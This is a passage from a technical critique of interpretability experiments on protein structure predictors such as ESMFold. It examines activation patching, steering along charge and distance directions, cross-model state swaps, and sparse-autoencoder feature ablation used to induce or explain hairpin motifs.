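Pair states also go straight to the structure module. To test this route, Lu and colleagues multiplied all the pair states of 600 proteins by factors from 0 to 2 just before that module. Larger factors expanded the predicted structure and smaller ones contracted it, whereas scaling the residue states had almost no effect on its geometry. The late hairpins probably come mostly from this direct route and less from the change in attention.

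### Which entries to replace

An experimenter who swaps pair states has to decide whether to include pairs with one residue inside the region and one outside, which link the region to the rest of the chain. The main experiment replaced only pairs with both residues inside. A wider mask also included the linking pairs.

In a protein of 100 residues with a patched region of 20, the narrow mask covers 20 × 20 = 400 of the 10,000 pair states. The wide mask covers every pair with at least one residue in the region, which is 10,000 − 80 × 80 = 3,600 pair states, or nine times as many.

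Pair patches with the wide mask worked from about block 25 to the last block, 47, while those with the narrow mask became less effective towards the end. Lu and colleagues suggest that the network needs several blocks to adjust the region's relations to its surroundings, and that the wide mask supplies these relations directly. This is plausible, but in the 100-residue example the wide mask also copies nine times as much of the donor as the narrow one. It also makes matching harder, since residues outside the region now need counterparts in the donor, and the two proteins may have nothing in common there.

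#### Changing the sequence instead

The researchers also replaced the amino acids in the base protein's region with the donor's and ran ESMFold normally. This produced hairpins less often than patching both kinds of state throughout the trunk. They infer that the trunk's states carry information beyond the region's sequence.

ESM-2 computes each residue's vector from the whole chain, so a state copied from the donor carries information about the residue's surroundings there as well as its amino acid. If the experimenter instead edits the sequence, ESM-2 computes vectors for the same amino acids from their new surroundings. Patching can therefore produce a hairpin that ESMFold would not predict for the combined sequence, so a successful patch is not a prediction about a real hybrid protein.

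Patching the encoder or the structure module worked much less well than patching the trunk. The encoder result is surprising because replacing the encoder's final output should give the trunk much the same donor states as a residue patch at block 0. The earlier version describes replacing states in all 33 layers of ESM-2. However, *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) numbers the final layer of ESMFold's encoder 36, and the trunk gives that layer a weight of 0.90 when it combines the encoder's layers. If the patch missed the last layers, it would be a poor test of the encoder.

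### Steering charge and distance

Patching copies a whole state at once, so it does not show which property of the donor caused the effect. Lu and colleagues tested electric charge because opposite charges on facing strands help hold a hairpin together. They averaged ESMFold's states for positively charged residues in 200 helical proteins, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a charge direction $v$.

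They then added a multiple of $v$ to the residue states of one helix and subtracted it from those of the neighbouring helix. The multiple was three standard deviations of the natural variation along $v$. Across about 500 cases per model, this induced hairpins in all three predictors, mainly when applied in early blocks.

In one control, giving both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms further apart in early blocks. In another, giving two helices opposite charges brought them closer. Both results agree with electrostatics, but the controls started from different structures. Strands in a hairpin are already close, so many kinds of damage could separate them, and a general collapse would bring two helices together. Applying both kinds of steering to the same structures would distinguish charge from these alternatives more clearly.

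Lu and colleagues note on the project page that the protein begins to collapse as opposite-charge steering gets stronger, perhaps because the charges attract or because the states are off-distribution. In the earlier version, they excluded structures whose radius of gyration, a measure of overall size, fell below 90% of its original value. Better evidence comes from a later test on proteins of at most 40 residues, in which the distance between strands changed smoothly with steering strength in all three models. This fits a graded signal better than a sudden breakdown.

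For late blocks, they tested the role of the distance between residues. A linear probe could predict this distance from the pair state of two residues with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. They moved the pair states of facing residues along the probe's direction, aiming for 5.5 Å, the usual spacing across a hairpin. This induced hairpins most often when done in middle to late blocks. The earlier version counted hydrogen bonds between the strands instead of complete hairpins, and about 40% of the facing pairs formed bonds at the peak.

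That earlier experiment moved the pair states by 20 standard deviations along the distance direction, far beyond their natural variation. It shows that later computation responds to this direction as if it represented distance, but it is weaker evidence about how the network uses the small differences found in ordinary proteins, because such a large change could activate pathways that ordinary proteins do not.

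### Swaps between models

Pair states from one predictor can also replace those of another. Lu and colleagues learned a linear map between the pair states of two models, converted one model's states, and inserted them into the other at the corresponding stage, where the second model could use them. If both models process the same protein, the residues already correspond, so the map only has to match the coordinates of the vectors.

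The researchers conclude that the three trunks have converged on a shared organisation. The swaps support a claim about what the pair states contain. Linear probes recover distances from all three models' late pair states, so a linear map that carried little besides distance might already produce a usable substitute. Two models can store the same distances but calculate them differently, so testing for a shared calculation would require showing that intermediate steps also correspond, on proteins not used to fit the map.

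### Removing single features from pair states

Patching a region replaces hundreds of pair states, but Liu and colleagues made much smaller changes inside the same ESMFold trunk. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each 128-number pair state becomes a combination of at most 16 of 4,096 features. A language model labelled the features with descriptions such as contact between distant residues or pairing of strands.

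Liu and colleagues then used integrated gradients to find features in one block that might influence features in a later block. To test a possible link, they removed the earlier feature from the pair states where it was active and measured the change in the later one.

The result depends heavily on the control. Suppose a later feature responds only to the first coordinate of a 128-dimensional state, and removing an earlier feature changes the first two coordinates by 3 and 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. This change has length 5. A random change of the same length typically alters the first coordinate by only about 0.4, so it has little effect on the later feature. A control that changes the first two coordinates by 3 and −4 also has length 5, but it has the same effect as removing the earlier feature because it changes the first coordinate by the same amount.

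Liu and colleagues used both controls, for residue features as well as pair features:

| | Residue features | Pair features |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 1,063 | 1,129 |
| Effect relative to a change of the same size | 56.6 times | 31.7 times |
| Effect relative to a change of the same size and alignment | 1.42 times | 1.64 times |
| Cases in which the effect exceeded this stricter control | 62% | 88% |

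Here "alignment" means how far the change points in the direction that the later feature responds to. For pair features, the stricter control reduces the ratio from 31.7 to 1.64, so most of the apparent effect comes from pushing in that direction. The remaining 64% (95% confidence interval 58% to 70%) is the better estimate of what the particular earlier feature adds.

Removing pair features also changed ESMFold's predicted distances by 1.81 times as much as the matched control did. But removing any single feature left the overall fold largely the same, so no single feature seems necessary for it. This is consistent with the patching results, because a fold can depend strongly on the pair states as a whole when many features contribute to it.

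The gradients also provide independent evidence about the two pathways. Links between pair features account for 65.2% of the total attribution, links from residue to pair features for 31.8%, links between residue features for 2.8%, and links from pair to residue features for only about 0.2%. This small share fits Lu and colleagues' finding that most hairpins survive without the pair-to-residue pathway, although attribution shares are estimates rather than results of interventions.

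The studies' results differ more on how accurately pair states encode distance. Liu and colleagues' linear probe explained 67% of the variation in distance at the final block, compared with about 90% in Lu and colleagues' late blocks. The two groups used different proteins and samples of pairs, which could account for the gap. In both studies, pair states predict distance much better than the chain separation they start from.

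### Failed trials, recycling and short motifs

About 60% of the trials failed even when the donor supplied both residue and pair states in every block. The narrow mask left the region's relations to the rest of the base protein unchanged, so the structure module may have received a hairpin whose surroundings still fitted a helix. Some donor hairpins may also depend on contacts outside the patched region. Sorting the failures by the number of such contacts would show whether either explanation holds. The failures alone do not show that the trunk lacks the relevant information.

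The successful patches also have limits. The earlier version reports that ESMFold had low confidence in the patched structures, and that some interventions created broken chains or overlapping atoms. Inverse folding, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a given structure, failed to find sequences that would fold into the patched structures. A successful patch shows that the replaced states are sufficient to produce the motif in that run, but not that ESMFold would normally reach such a structure.

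Lu and colleagues also switched off recycling, in which the network runs the trunk again using its previous results. They justify this by saying that recycling makes little difference for short proteins, but their test only partly supports that. For proteins under 100 residues, the predictions changed sharply between no recycling and one recycle, then changed little with more, and the experiments used no recycling. The helical base proteins in the earlier version had 100 to 400 residues, a range in which further recycling kept changing the predictions.

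Liu and colleagues found that residue states barely change after the first recycle, which suggests that one extra pass might be enough, although their comparison does not cover pair states. With recycling on, the experimenter would also have to decide whether to repeat the patch in each pass. If the patch is applied only in the first pass, the base protein's own residue states could overwrite it in the next, just as they overwrote the early pair patches.

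Both motifs involve residues that are close together along the chain, and a hairpin spans about 12 to 25 of them. Contacts between parts of a protein that are far apart along the chain may need a different mechanism. To test them, the experimenter would have to match two separate stretches of chain and the pair states that join them, and the stretches may be further apart in one protein than in the other.
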